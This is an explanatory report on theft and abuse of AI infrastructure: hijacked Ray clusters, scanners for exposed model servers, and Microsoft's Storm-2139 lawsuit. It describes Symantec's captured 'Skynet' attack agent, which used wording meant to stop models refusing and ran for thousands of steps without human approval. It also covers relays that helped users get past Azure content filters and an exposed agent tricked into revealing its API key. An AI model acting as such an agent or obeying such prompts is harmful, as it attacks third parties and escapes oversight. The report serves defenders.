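There is little sign of a trade in tools or access around these hijackings. The attackers used standard mining programs, free hosting and demonstration code for the Ray flaw that others had put online, so they did not need to buy an attack kit. Lumelsky and Elbaz suggest that the attackers could have sold the stolen logins or rented out the clusters for knocking websites offline, but they report no offers to do either.

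### Takedowns, rival miners and AI-written code

IronErn440 kept its scripts on the code-hosting site GitLab, and infected machines fetched the latest version every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the account on November 5, 2025, after Oligo's researchers reported it. Five days later, the attackers had moved the scripts to GitHub. GitHub blocked their account on November 17, and they had a new one within two hours.

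Lumelsky and Elbaz consider the quick recovery a sign of automation. They may be right, but a person can also open an account and upload some files in two hours, and the first move took much longer. The takedowns did not stop the campaign. After the move to GitHub, the attackers installed a miner that made better use of GPUs. They ranked first among the roughly one hundred members of a new mining pool, though a ranking in such a small pool is weak evidence of how much they earned.

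The attackers stored their scripts in public, so the researchers could watch them change. The scripts ended known mining programs and any other program that used more than a quarter of a processor, and they blocked connections to rival pools. They had to recognise the attackers' own miner to avoid shutting it down, and the attackers changed how they did this between November 2 and November 4, 2025. The attackers also changed firewall settings to keep other intruders out, which the owners had not done. When they attacked outside computers, they targeted a port that mining pools commonly use, so those targets may have been rivals too.

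This fighting made it harder for the attackers to stay hidden. Rival groups often killed the victim's own programs along with each other's miners, and an owner is more likely to notice a training run that stops than one that slows down.

Lumelsky and Elbaz also concluded that a language model had written much of the code. The scripts contained long explanatory notes and messages that did nothing, which are unusual in malware that its author expects to throw away. One comment read like a reply to the person who had requested the code. The attackers later deleted such comments from at least one script. The conclusion is probably right, although people also copy heavily annotated code from tutorials. AI may have saved IronErn440 time without giving it a new kind of attack, since TeamTNT had written worms that stole cloud keys years earlier, without help from today's models.

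### What the figure of 230,000 servers means

Lumelsky and Elbaz report that more than 230,000 Ray servers are reachable from the internet. The figure comes from Shodan and counts exposed servers, not compromised ones. Some of the servers are honeypots. Lumelsky and Elbaz say that attackers could use or had already used "a portion" of the rest, but do not say how large.

The growth in the number of exposed servers is uncertain too. The researchers compare that number with the few thousand they saw at the time of the first campaign, but elsewhere they call the increase tenfold, which would put the starting point above 20,000. Exposure probably rose a great deal, though these figures can't establish the rate.

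Oligo Security did not name any victims in either of its reports. It mentioned medical companies, video analytics companies and elite educational institutions in the first, and said in the second that many exposed servers belonged to startups and research labs. The most specific losses are the database login and the use of some very large clusters, at least one of which would cost more than $3 million a year to rent. The owner did not necessarily lose that amount, because someone already paying for the machines would have had the same bill but slower results. Oligo sells software that detects this kind of attack, and says the campaign did not affect its own customers.

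### An attack through the browser

Anyscale's case for leaving out a login depended on the network keeping outsiders from reaching Ray. A second flaw, CVE-2025-62593, could let an outsider reach Ray from inside a protected network. Its entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), is dated November 26, 2025, eight days after the ShadowRay 2.0 report.

This attack begins when a developer who has Ray running visits a malicious website or sees a malicious advertisement. The site uses DNS rebinding, which makes the browser treat the developer's own computer as part of the attacker's website. The browser can then submit a job, which Ray runs. A firewall is little help, because the request comes from a machine behind it. The browser can also submit jobs to other Ray installations on the same company network.

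Ray's developers had anticipated this kind of attack and programmed Ray to refuse requests from browsers, which it recognised by a label that browsers attach to their requests. But Firefox and Safari let a website change that label, according to the Ray project's security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025). Chrome users were safe only because a bug in Chrome prevents the change. A researcher at Oligo Security had suggested the weakness, and another researcher, then at the security firm Socket, turned it into a working attack.

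The advisory rates the flaw as critical, with a score of 9.4. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* rates it one level lower, as "Important", because the victim has to visit a malicious page. The distinction is reasonable, since an attacker can find open dashboards by scanning, but to exploit this flaw has to lure developers to a website or pay to show them an advertisement.

Attackers have exploited the Ray flaw CVE-2025-62593. On November 28, 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew only of demonstration code, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), the official catalogue record. CISA has since added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The vulnerability database record, OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), last updated in October 2026, links to the listing, and the software company Hexnode reports that CISA acted on evidence of active exploitation. The listing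 does not show how many victims there were.

Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-48198 · Anyscale · Ray* reports about 2,100 vulnerable installations but does not explain how the figure was derived. The 230,000 figure concerns a different flaw, so the lower number does not correct it. Many of the computers at risk from the browser attack are developers' own machines, which an internet scan would not find.

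### Ray adds a login

Ray 2.52.0 fixed the browser flaw and added the login that researchers had wanted since 2023. The login requires every user and every machine in the cluster to present a token, which is a secret string. Anyscale left it off by default, as Ray's *Token Authentication* confirms. GCVE's catalogue entry *GHSA-gx77-xgc2-4888* (2025) soon listed that default as a flaw in its own right. It describes how an attacker could still run programs on a cluster whose owner had not turned the login on, and notes that the developers planned to change the default.

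According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns the login on by default for clusters that run on a single user's machine, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. The maintainers have therefore adopted the default that the researchers argued for. They have not changed their position on networks, and Ray's security guide still says that the login token adds to isolation and does not replace it.

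Clusters on older versions of Ray stay open until somebody upgrades them or turns the login on, and administrators can turn it off in newer versions. Everyone on a cluster shares the same login token. A thief who finds the token in a settings file and can reach the cluster can do as much as any intruder could before the login was added. Credential stealers already collect such files from developers' computers, so the login may lead some attackers to steal tokens instead of scanning for open clusters.

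Companies that package Ray for others can enforce isolation themselves. Red Hat has done this in version 3.0 of OpenShift AI, its platform for running AI systems, which by default applies the network restrictions that Ray's maintainers recommend. This follows Anyscale's original reasoning about networks but doesn't rely on every customer reading the documentation.

### A leaked token and a bigger machine

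In a case that Mandiant investigated in April 2026, an attacker used an access token that a developer had left exposed on GitHub to enter the victim's Google Cloud account. A login on Ray would have made no difference. The attacker could also order more machines through the account, while the Ray hijackers were limited to the ones they found.

The attacker first enabled Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for businesses, ITmedia reports. The attacker then installed LiteLLM and Manus, an AI agent, and changed the victim's firewall so that anyone on the internet could reach them. In the Ray cases, the owners had left their own systems exposed. A new service account, a login meant for programs, let the attacker return even if the victim cancelled the original token.

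Accounts differ on whether the attacker obtained the GPUs. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) states that the attacker started GPU machines at the victim's expense. ITmedia's more detailed account reports that the attacker requested a larger allowance of Nvidia RTX 6000 GPUs and ran several machines with 48 virtual processors each. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, also mentions new machines and a request for more graphics hardware. The victim paid for large machines, but these accounts don't establish whether Google granted the extra GPUs or how much the victim was billed.

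The attackers also had different purposes. IronErn440 used AI hardware to mine cryptocurrency, while the April intruder wanted to run AI systems and used the victim's data in them. The ShadowRay 2.0 scripts also searched for Amazon cloud keys, so IronErn440 could have tried something similar, but Lumelsky and Elbaz don't describe it ordering new machines.

A hijacked Ray cluster may show defenders little except unexplained load, and even that may be missing from Ray's own dashboard. An intruder who wants more GPUs than a cloud account allows has to request them from the provider, and defenders can look for that request. *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* (Lojo, 2026) advises firms that manage cloud accounts for others to review such requests when software submits them automatically.

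## Tools built to find exposed model servers and AI keys

The Ray hijackers only had to know whether a cluster would run their test job. A thief who wants to use a model or sell access to it also needs to know which model a server offers, since an expensive commercial model is worth far more than a small free one. Attackers have written scanners that identify the model. Some newer tools also break into the servers they find, and a few leave the planning to an AI agent, a program that carries out each step a language model chooses.

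### Harmless questions

GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions on its decoy Ollama servers, and 80,469 of them came from two internet addresses over eleven days, starting on December 28, 2025. Both addresses had a long record of scanning for more than 200 flaws in other software, and GreyNoise concluded that a professional group was compiling a list of targets.

Most model servers and gateways accept requests in OpenAI's format, so one scanner can test many kinds of server. Each request contains a model name and a question. This scanner used both OpenAI's and Google's formats and tried more than 73 model names, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. A gateway that answered a request for Claude was probably connected to a paid account. An ordinary Ollama server would return an error, because Anthropic does not let people download Claude.

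The scanner sent "hi" 32,716 times, and any sensible reply shows that the model works. It also asked how many states the United States has, what the date was, which model was answering, and how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". GreyNoise thinks the attackers chose such questions to identify the model without setting off an alarm. Models sometimes give the wrong name for themselves, so the other answers help confirm which model is running. Older models often miscounted the letters, and a model with no clock or web access can only guess the date. The questions may also have helped the attackers spot decoys that send everyone the same reply.

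The remaining 12% of sessions include the campaign that tried to make the decoys contact outside machines, mainly by abusing Ollama's model-download function. The requests came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% had the same technical signature, which suggests shared software. GreyNoise thinks the senders were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters, although 1,688 sessions in 48 hours around Christmas seemed excessive for legitimate research.

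A list of working servers is useful even to someone who doesn't plan to use them, because they can sell access to others. Techzine reports that Operation Bizarre Bazaar used separate systems to scan for exposed servers, test them and resell access.

### A scanner for ComfyUI

ComfyUI is a popular program for generating images with AI. Users connect nodes, each of which does one step of the work, and can install more nodes written by other people. Some of these added nodes run any Python code the user types in. That may be acceptable on a home computer, but many people run ComfyUI on rented cloud machines with powerful GPUs and no login. Anyone who finds such a server can use these nodes to run their own code on it.

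On March 12, 2026, researchers at Censys found a server where an attacker had left a folder of tools open to the public. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) reports that the folder grew from a few files to more than a hundred over the following days.

The simplest tool checked a list of addresses for ComfyUI and noted which models each server had. A larger one scanned addresses in the Amazon, Google and Oracle clouds, starting a new cycle every three to four hours. It looked for ComfyUI nodes that run code and used any it found to install malware. If a server had no such node, the tool tried to add one through ComfyUI's add-on manager, restarted ComfyUI and attacked again. The malicious job produced a blank image so it would finish without an error message, and the tool then deleted the server's job history.

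Censys counted more than 1,000 ComfyUI servers that anyone could reach, excluding the decoys it recognised, but that count doesn't show how many were hijacked. The attacker's own log of one scanning cycle is better evidence of break-ins. The scanner covered about 6,400 addresses, found 624 ComfyUI servers, marked 214 as vulnerable and recorded 97 successful attacks.

Some of those 97 may not have been real victims. The attacker's logs contained many decoys, and when Censys checked servers that the scanner had marked as vulnerable, some required a login. The owners may have added the login after an attack, or the scanner may have been wrong. The figure of 624 also looks too high. If ComfyUI servers were as common across the attacker's full list of 105,210 addresses, the list would have contained about 10,000 of them, ten times as many as Censys could see. Either the attacker began with the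 most promising addresses or many of the 624 were decoys. But the log covers only one cycle of a scanner that ran continuously, so the campaign's total could be well above 97.

The malware mined the cryptocurrencies Monero on a server's CPUs and Conflux on its GPUs. It was hard to remove because it kept spare copies around the system, and a fake node called "GPU Performance Monitor" downloaded it again every six hours. The attacker also altered the workflow that ComfyUI loads when it starts, so restarting the program could reinfect the machine. The mining account had no income on March 11 and was making money by March 28, though Censys doesn't report how much.

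As on the Ray clusters, miners competed for the machines. This attacker's malware shut down more than a hundred kinds of competing program and changed the settings of one rival, Hisana, so that its earnings went to the attacker's wallet. A version from April 2026 reserved the GPU for its own miner, which an owner trying to make an image would probably have noticed. It also spread to unprotected Docker and Redis systems nearby, the same software that TeamTNT's worms had attacked years earlier.

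The attacker also used the servers as relays, which pass on other people's internet traffic so that it seems to come from the victim. The attacker's control panel had a section for managing these relays, which were disguised as ordinary web servers, and could export their addresses in a format suited to subscribers. Censys first suggests that the attacker "maybe" planned to resell this access, then states in the same report that the panel was meant for selling it. The first claim is better supported, because Censys describes no customer, price or advertisement.

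### Exposed Ollama servers as hosts for malware

Ollama lets users create a custom model by adding instructions and settings to an existing one. If the server has no login, strangers can do this too. *Decentralized Threat*, by the internet traffic and security company Akamai, describes an attack on a decoy in which someone tried to create a model whose settings hid a command to download malware. In another request, the attacker asked the AI to download and run the malware installer.

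The attacker used the model only as packaging for the malware. Akamai's evidence comes from an attempt on a decoy, so it doesn't show how often this works on real servers. The malware combined a Monero miner with a backdoor and limited the miner to half the processor's capacity to avoid attention. Infected machines passed instructions among themselves, so defenders had no central server to block.

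Other intruders use the model's answers to run hacking tools. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a tool that connected to an exposed Ollama server on June 12, 2026, and used it for about eight and a half hours. The tool prompted the model to identify a target's software, match it to known flaws, write an attack and pick passwords out of stolen files. It sent its full instructions with every request, so Sysdig's researchers could see from the traffic how the whole tool worked.

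The tool used the model only to propose attacks, and a separate program checked whether they had worked. The author was still writing the tool while using it. Functions for finding passwords and searching copied databases appeared during the first day, and all of them were in place when the tool returned on June 14. The tool requested three models by name, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, none of which Ollama offers. Clark infers that the author had switched from paid services to a stranger's free server without rewriting the tool.

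Every target was on a private network, including addresses used by HackTheBox, a training site for security testers. Clark acknowledges that the author's intentions are unclear and that the tool may have a legitimate purpose, though the computing power was stolen either way. Decoys run by Zenity Labs recorded a clearer case, in which an agent called Strix had a live target. Another operator sent a decoy a large collection of hacking tools but gave it no target.

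Clark says researchers have catalogued roughly 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in more than 130 countries. He cites Cisco's survey as support, but that survey found far fewer. Shodan's count in April 2026 was about a seventh of Clark's figure. A catalogue compiled over a longer period would include servers that were online only briefly, which may explain part of the difference.

### An agent that searches for models to borrow

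Symantec, a security company, captured a more ambitious tool in the summer of 2026. Its researchers had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and an attack agent sent it a complete set of instructions, as it would to a real model. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* reports that the instructions defined about 74 tools. Some scanned the internet for targets or attacked websites built with common frameworks, and others copied databases or controlled a botnet.

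The agent uses the borrowed model only to make decisions. It sends the model a goal and a list of tools, the model picks a tool, and the agent's own software runs it against a separate victim. The model's owner therefore pays to plan an attack on someone else, and the attackers don't need an account that OpenAI or Anthropic could close.

A setting called "Skynet" contained instructions for the model to keep finding and infecting machines, for up to 100,000 steps, without asking a person for approval. The instructions also included wording intended to stop commercial models from refusing. Some tools looked for more leaked keys and open model servers, so each theft could in principle supply the computing power for the next.

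Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) notes that Symantec's decoy received the agent's instructions but did not run the tools. A day later, the decoy received a request from a different address to decode a script for installing a Monero miner. The script was written to find folders belonging to camera software and hide the miner there. The decoy saved the script without running it. Symantec's capture shows that someone had built the agent and was trying to use it. It is unknown whether a real model ever carried out the agent's plan, even for ten steps.

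TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* goes further and reports that the agent installed miners and stole credentials, though it acknowledges that Symantec gave no number of compromised victims. The article treats the agent's instructions to steal credentials as evidence that the thefts took place.

The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were simpler attempts to identify models, try stolen keys or find settings files, so the total does not measure the agent's activity either.

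In an earlier experiment, AI agents appeared to be rare among attackers. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) set up decoys that imitated ordinary servers with remote login. They planted text that a language model might obey but a conventional script would ignore, and measured how quickly each visitor responded. In about three months they recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and found eight possible AI agents, roughly one per million attempts. Symantec used a different kind of decoy and published no comparable count, so the two studies can't show how fast the number has grown.

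An agent that runs on someone else's exposed server is also limited by the model it finds there. Many of these servers run small models, which would probably struggle to choose among 74 tools over thousands of steps. Clark's attacker divided the work into narrow tasks with strict rules for each answer, which made the work easier for the model. Symantec's agent would have worked better with a stolen key to a leading commercial model, and it had tools to look for one.

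### Agents that collect keys

Some attackers use AI mainly to build and repair ordinary theft tools. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* (2026) describes Bissa scanner, an operation that attacked websites through a flaw in React, a widely used web programming library. Its server held records of more than 900 successful attacks, and its cloud storage contained over 30,000 settings files with distinct names. Keys for AI providers were the largest category of stolen credentials. The operator used Claude Code to understand the scanner's code and fix problems, but conventional software carried out the attacks.

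Mandiant investigated a campaign in the second quarter of 2026 in which an attacker, apparently after money, broke into an organisation's cloud account and set up several AI agents there. The agents planned, built and ran a mass search for credentials in less than six hours and obtained thousands belonging to other organisations. Help Net Security reports that they managed the scanning, fixed faults and changed internet addresses without human intervention. The traffic appeared to have a legitimate source because it came from the compromised cloud account.

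A human attacker still prepared the operation by supplying a prompt and a set of written playbooks, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. The playbooks existed before the agents started, so the six hours may not include the time it took to write them. The published figure is the number of credentials taken, and it doesn't show how many still worked or what the attacker did with them.

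The server on which Google found more than 23,800 stolen secrets used a system called Recon to sort them. When Google discovered the server, it was open to outsiders and held instruction files for AI agents, along with folders belonging to OpenClaw. Soon afterwards, the exposed folder became a working dashboard that organised and tested the secrets in real time. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that Google sees this as a change in method. Older credential stealers collect whatever is on an infected computer, while these agents look for vulnerable systems, attack them and add the results to the collection.

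There may be far fewer victims than the 23,800 secrets, since one company's settings file can contain many. Google has not published evidence that Recon's owner sold any of them, although a dashboard that separates working keys from dead ones would be useful to a seller.

In September 2026 Google's analysts had not yet seen criminals use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets. By November they had found a case in which attackers automated both finding and exploiting flaws, with no human involved. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes exploit_agent, the software Google found on another exposed server. The software compared web applications before and after a security update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, then wrote and launched an attack. A note in Russian labelled its AI keys as being for automatic exploitation.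 The server also held stolen data, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

### How much a specialised tool adds

Anyone can get a list of open servers from Shodan, so a specialised scanner has to do more than find them. The attackers GreyNoise observed could identify the gateways that led to paid models. The ComfyUI scanner made more servers exploitable by installing a malicious package on them. In the logged cycle, only 80 servers already had a node that would run the attacker's code, but the scanner recorded 97 successful attacks, most of them after it had installed the package.

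AI agents mainly save labour. Nobody had to repair a broken scanner at night during the six-hour campaign, and Symantec's researchers found no new technique among the 74 tools they captured. They think the danger comes from combining familiar techniques so that a less skilled operator can run them all by stating a goal. AlienFox and Legion did something similar for cloud crime, but buyers still had to learn how to use those kits.

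Automation has drawbacks for attackers. Google's analysts find that attacks run by AI agents are faster but less stealthy, and leave traces that make them easier to catch, although the analysts expect their stealth to improve. AI also produces a lot of attack code that fails. After PHP's developers fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online, and defenders still had to check each one.

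Speed is harder for defenders to deal with. John Hultquist of Google expects criminals to favour attacks that finish before anyone can respond, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). If a company took a day to read an alert, the six-hour campaign would already be over. Protections in place before the scan therefore matter more than a fast investigation.

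### Protections that defeat the tools

The simplest protection is to keep model servers off the public internet. Scanners then can't reach an Ollama server to query or reconfigure it. Owners who need remote access can put the server behind a proxy, an intermediary that checks each visitor's login. Clark recommends this for Ollama, and it would also have stopped the ComfyUI scanner, because all of the scanner's methods depended on reaching the program without a password.

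A login only helps if outsiders can't guess it. Zenity Labs deliberately left a default placeholder key on a decoy LiteLLM gateway, and an intruder used it to connect a coding agent. Companies also need to install security updates promptly. React's developers released a fix for the flaw Bissa scanner exploits in December 2025, months before the operator collected the 30,000 files. Tools like exploit_agent leave companies less time to install updates because they start from the update.

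GreyNoise advises defenders to watch for the scanner's test questions and to block its addresses. This takes little effort, but attackers can change the questions in minutes, and Clark warns that addresses often change between operations. An owner who doesn't know that a server is exposed is probably not reading its logs either, and may notice only that the machine is busy. Clark suggests that organisations scan their own networks for open model servers, as an attacker would.

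None of this stops a thief who already has a valid key. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* recommends giving each service its own key, setting limits on use and raising an alarm when use jumps. These measures reduce the damage a stolen key can do, and the alarm may reveal the theft.

An attacker found an exposed dashboard for an AI agent belonging to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and got the agent to reveal the key it used to access its model provider. According to Biometric Update, the attacker used the key for about three weeks and consumed roughly $600,000 in credits. A login on the dashboard would have blocked that route to the key, and a low spending limit would have cut the attacker off much sooner.

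## Storm-2139 and the first tools for using stolen AI accounts

By the spring of 2024, criminals had tools for testing stolen AI keys and for sharing access without handing over the keys. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described an attack that Sysdig's researchers had observed, and gave the crime its name. That July, Microsoft discovered people using its customers' keys to make prohibited images, often sexual ones of celebrities. Its lawsuit against them gives an unusually detailed account of who built, supplied and used such tools, although it presents only Microsoft's side.

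### The attack that Sysdig named

The attacker got in through an outdated copy of Laravel, the web framework that Androxgh0st also targets, and stole cloud credentials from the machine. They then tried to use Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting out AI models. Sysdig's researchers found the attacker's script, which could test credentials for ten AI services, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Microsoft's Azure and Google's Vertex AI.

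The script sent a deliberately faulty request rather than a real question, and read the error message, which showed whether the account could use the model. This presumably added nothing to the victim's bill. The script also checked whether the account kept a record of prompts and replies. Sysdig had set up this recording itself, which suggests that the account was a decoy.

The script also referred to OAI Reverse Proxy, a free program that relays requests from many users to many AI accounts without showing users the keys. Its developers say it does not use Amazon keys from accounts that record prompts, for the sake of "privacy". This also prevents a victim from reading what the thieves asked. Sysdig saw requests that matched this program and used the stolen credentials.

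Sysdig's report states that the attackers intended to sell access to other criminals. The only evidence it gives is the relay, and it describes no buyer, price or advertisement. A group of friends could use the same software to share stolen keys for free.

### Where the figure of $46,000 a day comes from

Sysdig warned that an attack like this could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. Amazon then charged $0.008 per thousand tokens that a customer sent to Claude 2 and $0.024 per thousand that the model produced. Sysdig took the average, $0.016, and assumed that the thief would use the default limit of 500,000 tokens a minute, all day, in four of Amazon's regions:

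500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080

This is a ceiling because few thieves would keep an account at its limit every minute in four regions. The average price is also high for ordinary chat, because chat programs resend the whole conversation with each new message, so most of the tokens are cheaper input tokens. A larger allowance, more regions or a more expensive model would raise the ceiling. A thief who reached the limit would stop the victim from using the models.

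Sysdig's September update, *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), suggests that ordinary use was much lower. On most days Sysdig counted only hundreds of requests. At 2,000 tokens each, several hundred requests would have cost less than $30 at Claude 2's prices. The busiest three hours, on July 11, had 61,000 requests, which would have cost about $2,000 on the same assumption. Long conversations and newer models could multiply both amounts.

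In the update, Sysdig raised its estimate to a potential cost of more than $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus, a more expensive model. A month later, a press release from Sysdig (2024) listed "$100,000+ lost per day" among the highlights of its annual report. Readers could easily mistake that figure for a typical measured loss.

### Switching on models that victims had left off

In 2024, Amazon's customers had to request access to each model before they could use it. Amazon approved some requests automatically and required a short form for others. The attackers in Sysdig's first report used models that were already enabled. By September, other attackers were trying to enable more. In one log that Sysdig published, an attacker enabled a model made by AI21 Labs, but attempts to submit what seems to have been the form failed. Sysdig concluded that companies should not treat leaving a model disabled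 as a security measure.

The earlier script checked whether an account recorded prompts, and its users avoided accounts that did. Some later attackers turned the recording off instead. This hid what they asked, but Amazon's basic activity log still showed which models they used. When Amazon introduced another way to send requests to its models, attackers were using it within 30 days. A company whose alarms covered only the old method would have missed those requests.

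Other attackers never checked whether anyone was recording them, so Sysdig could read their prompts. About 95% of the prompts involved role-play. Sysdig traced one user to a Russian university, where the user wanted help with a student project about a chatbot. Amazon had restricted its services in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and Sysdig believes the student reached Claude through a bot hosted abroad. Another attacker asked a model to write a program that would collect Claude's replies in bulk. The program sent its requests through a relay and started again whenever Claude refused, because a model can answer the same request differently.

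These prompts come only from the less careful attackers, so they may not represent what professionals wanted. The crime may well have been spreading, but Sysdig's growth figures are too weak to establish how fast. Sysdig reported a tenfold increase in requests during July 2024, but two bursts accounted for 76,000 of the 85,000 requests it counted. It also reported that the number of internet addresses involved had doubled, apparently in attacks on a single set of credentials.

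### How Microsoft's customers lost their keys

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for the group it sued. In Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company says it noticed the misuse in late July 2024 and found that the keys belonged to several customers, including American companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

In its complaint, Microsoft alleges a pattern of systematic theft but admits that it does not know precisely how the defendants got all of the keys. It adds that at least one defendant had been active on a website that trades in stolen data. Microsoft's announcement, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), published the same day, says that the group collected exposed credentials from public sources. Both descriptions could be true if public sources supplied only some of the keys. The complaint is more cautious and probably safer to rely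 on.

### What the software did

Microsoft's complaint describes two programs. De3u ran on the user's computer and provided a simple page for typing requests to DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, so users did not have to write any code. A relay, which the complaint calls the "oai reverse proxy", passed those requests to Azure. Together, the programs attached a stolen key and made each request look like it came from a paying customer's software. The relay then saved a copy of the finished image on a rented Amazon computer in Virginia and sent the result back to the user.

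Azure checks requests and results for forbidden content, and it can rewrite a request before DALL-E receives it. Microsoft alleges that de3u tried to prevent this rewriting and told users when Azure rejected a request. Users could then compare accepted and rejected requests to learn how to get around the filters. The defendants' system could also remove hidden data that identified an image as made with Azure. That data includes Microsoft's trademark, so Microsoft sued for trademark violations as well as hacking, copyright violations and racketeering.

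The relay is almost certainly the program that Sysdig saw in May 2024, since the names match and both connect users to pools of AI accounts. Microsoft calls the relay custom-built, while Sysdig describes an open-source project that anyone could use. Both descriptions can be true, because the complaint links one public copy of the code to a person in Illinois and accuses others of running modified versions. But unconnected thieves could use the same free software, so Sysdig and Microsoft may have been watching different people.

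### Creators, providers and users

Microsoft divides Storm-2139 into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the images. These roles overlapped. Microsoft calls the four defendants named in its announcement the primary developers, but its chart of the group lists three of them as providers. One of the three is a man in Iran known as Fiz, who allegedly controlled de3u's code, some of the stolen keys and the web page where people could get the tool.

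The other two providers, Drago in the United Kingdom and Asakuri in Vietnam, allegedly ran versions of the relay that reached Azure and the AI services of several other companies. The fourth named defendant, CG-Dot in Hong Kong, allegedly built a version for Google's cloud and had Google keys that appear to be stolen. A fifth person, apparently in Austria, was associated with a website that was part of the network.

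Microsoft accuses four unnamed users of making misogynistic images and intimate images of celebrities without their consent. Three others, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, allegedly used the stolen access but do not seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. They may only have wanted to generate images at someone else's expense. The Russian student in Sysdig's logs also had an ordinary use for stolen access, so some of the early demand came from people with no interest in hacking or forbidden images.

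Microsoft alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images in total. It was in a good position to count them because Azure normally stores prompts and results for up to 30 days. Microsoft sensibly left the images, prompts and celebrities' names out of its filings to avoid spreading the material or exposing the victims, but this means outsiders can't check the count.

### What the group sold

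The complaint alleges that the providers sold the group's "technological capabilities" to other people, with detailed instructions for making harmful images. Microsoft's announcement adds that the group resold access to AI services, often with different levels of service at different prices. The announcement doesn't give the prices, the number of paying customers or the providers' earnings. Microsoft had hoped to find out how the services made money, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*.

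One email to Microsoft's lawyers described a website and a server on the chat service Discord where people sold Azure keys, and a relay with more than 3,500 users. The sender also accused the relay's operators of stealing keys and lying about donations. If the email was accurate, customers could buy keys outright as well as use them through a relay. But Microsoft suspects that several of the emails came from members trying to blame one another, so the number of users is unreliable.

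Microsoft's losses are also unclear. The company alleges that its costs and the value of the stolen service each exceeded $5,000, but $5,000 is the minimum loss required for its claim under the hacking law. Under copyright law, it asks for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 times someone got around its protections, as an alternative to proving its actual losses. That comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million. It asks for the same amount again for trafficking in the tools. The law sets these rates, so the totals do not measure what the thefts cost Microsoft or its customers.

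### How the seizure exposed the group

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on December 19, 2024. It filed the case under seal, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025), so the defendants had no public warning. Microsoft believed at the time that three of the ten had built the system and the other seven had used it, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Sues Group for Creating Tools to Bypass Azure AI Security* (2025). It also believed all three builders lived outside the United States.

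The court allowed Microsoft to take over a website that the company considered central to the operation. Microsoft could then redirect the site's traffic to its own servers for investigators to study. CyberScoop reports that the company also won permission to gather evidence earlier in the lawsuit than usual and to preserve evidence where the group's systems were hosted.

The court papers became public on Friday, January 10, 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The next day, one of Microsoft's lawyers received an email with the subject "drago" that accused a man of using and selling Azure access. On a discussion board, someone wrote that Fiz had leaked his own first name on code-sharing sites, and another post linked to a LinkedIn profile. People in the group's channels also published the names and personal details of Microsoft's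 lawyers, sometimes with photographs.

Microsoft's amended complaint, filed on February 27, listed six alleged builders and suppliers, up from three. Microsoft had names for four of them and had found that one of the original three lived in Illinois. It says it identified them through its investigation and evidence it obtained through the court. It doesn't say whether the tips helped, so the lawsuit may have done more to identify the group than the quarrel it set off did.

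Microsoft describes the effect on the group as a powerful deterrent. The quarrel shows that some members feared being identified, but it doesn't show that they gave up. The misuse of the keys had already ended in September 2024, three months before the seizure. Microsoft said in its complaint that the misuse would have continued if the company had not cancelled the customers' keys and issued new ones.

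### The case since February 2025

Microsoft dropped its claims against the Illinois defendant in case prosecutors wanted to bring charges, but kept the right to sue again. For the same reason, it did not name another person it had identified in Florida. The company said it was preparing to refer people to law enforcement in the United States and other countries. It sought damages and profits from the remaining defendants, and a permanent injunction against them.

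Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's operations up to June 2026, includes no arrest, settlement or judgment in its entry for this case. In the entry, Microsoft calls the group FizzDogg and says the seizure cut off the group's income. The list includes arrests in Nigeria linked to one phishing service and prison sentences in Egypt linked to another, so Microsoft would probably have mentioned a similar result against Storm-2139. Even if Microsoft won damages, it would have trouble collecting them from someone in Iran.

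### Why access was easier to sell than software

Licensing the software alone probably made little money. Anyone could get de3u from a public web page, and the relay's code was free too, so a seller would have competed with free copies, as sellers of the earlier cloud kits did. De3u was also useless without a working key, so the repeat business was in stolen access, as it had been in the cloud. Microsoft's reference to levels of service fits continuing access better than a one-time licence, although the providers may have sold both.

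Selling access through a relay also gives the seller more control than selling keys. Someone who buys a key can copy it, resell it or use it so heavily that the owner notices. A relay operator can limit each customer's use, cut off anyone who doesn't pay and replace a dead key without the customer noticing. The services that Google called LLM Mixers in 2026 work in much the same way.

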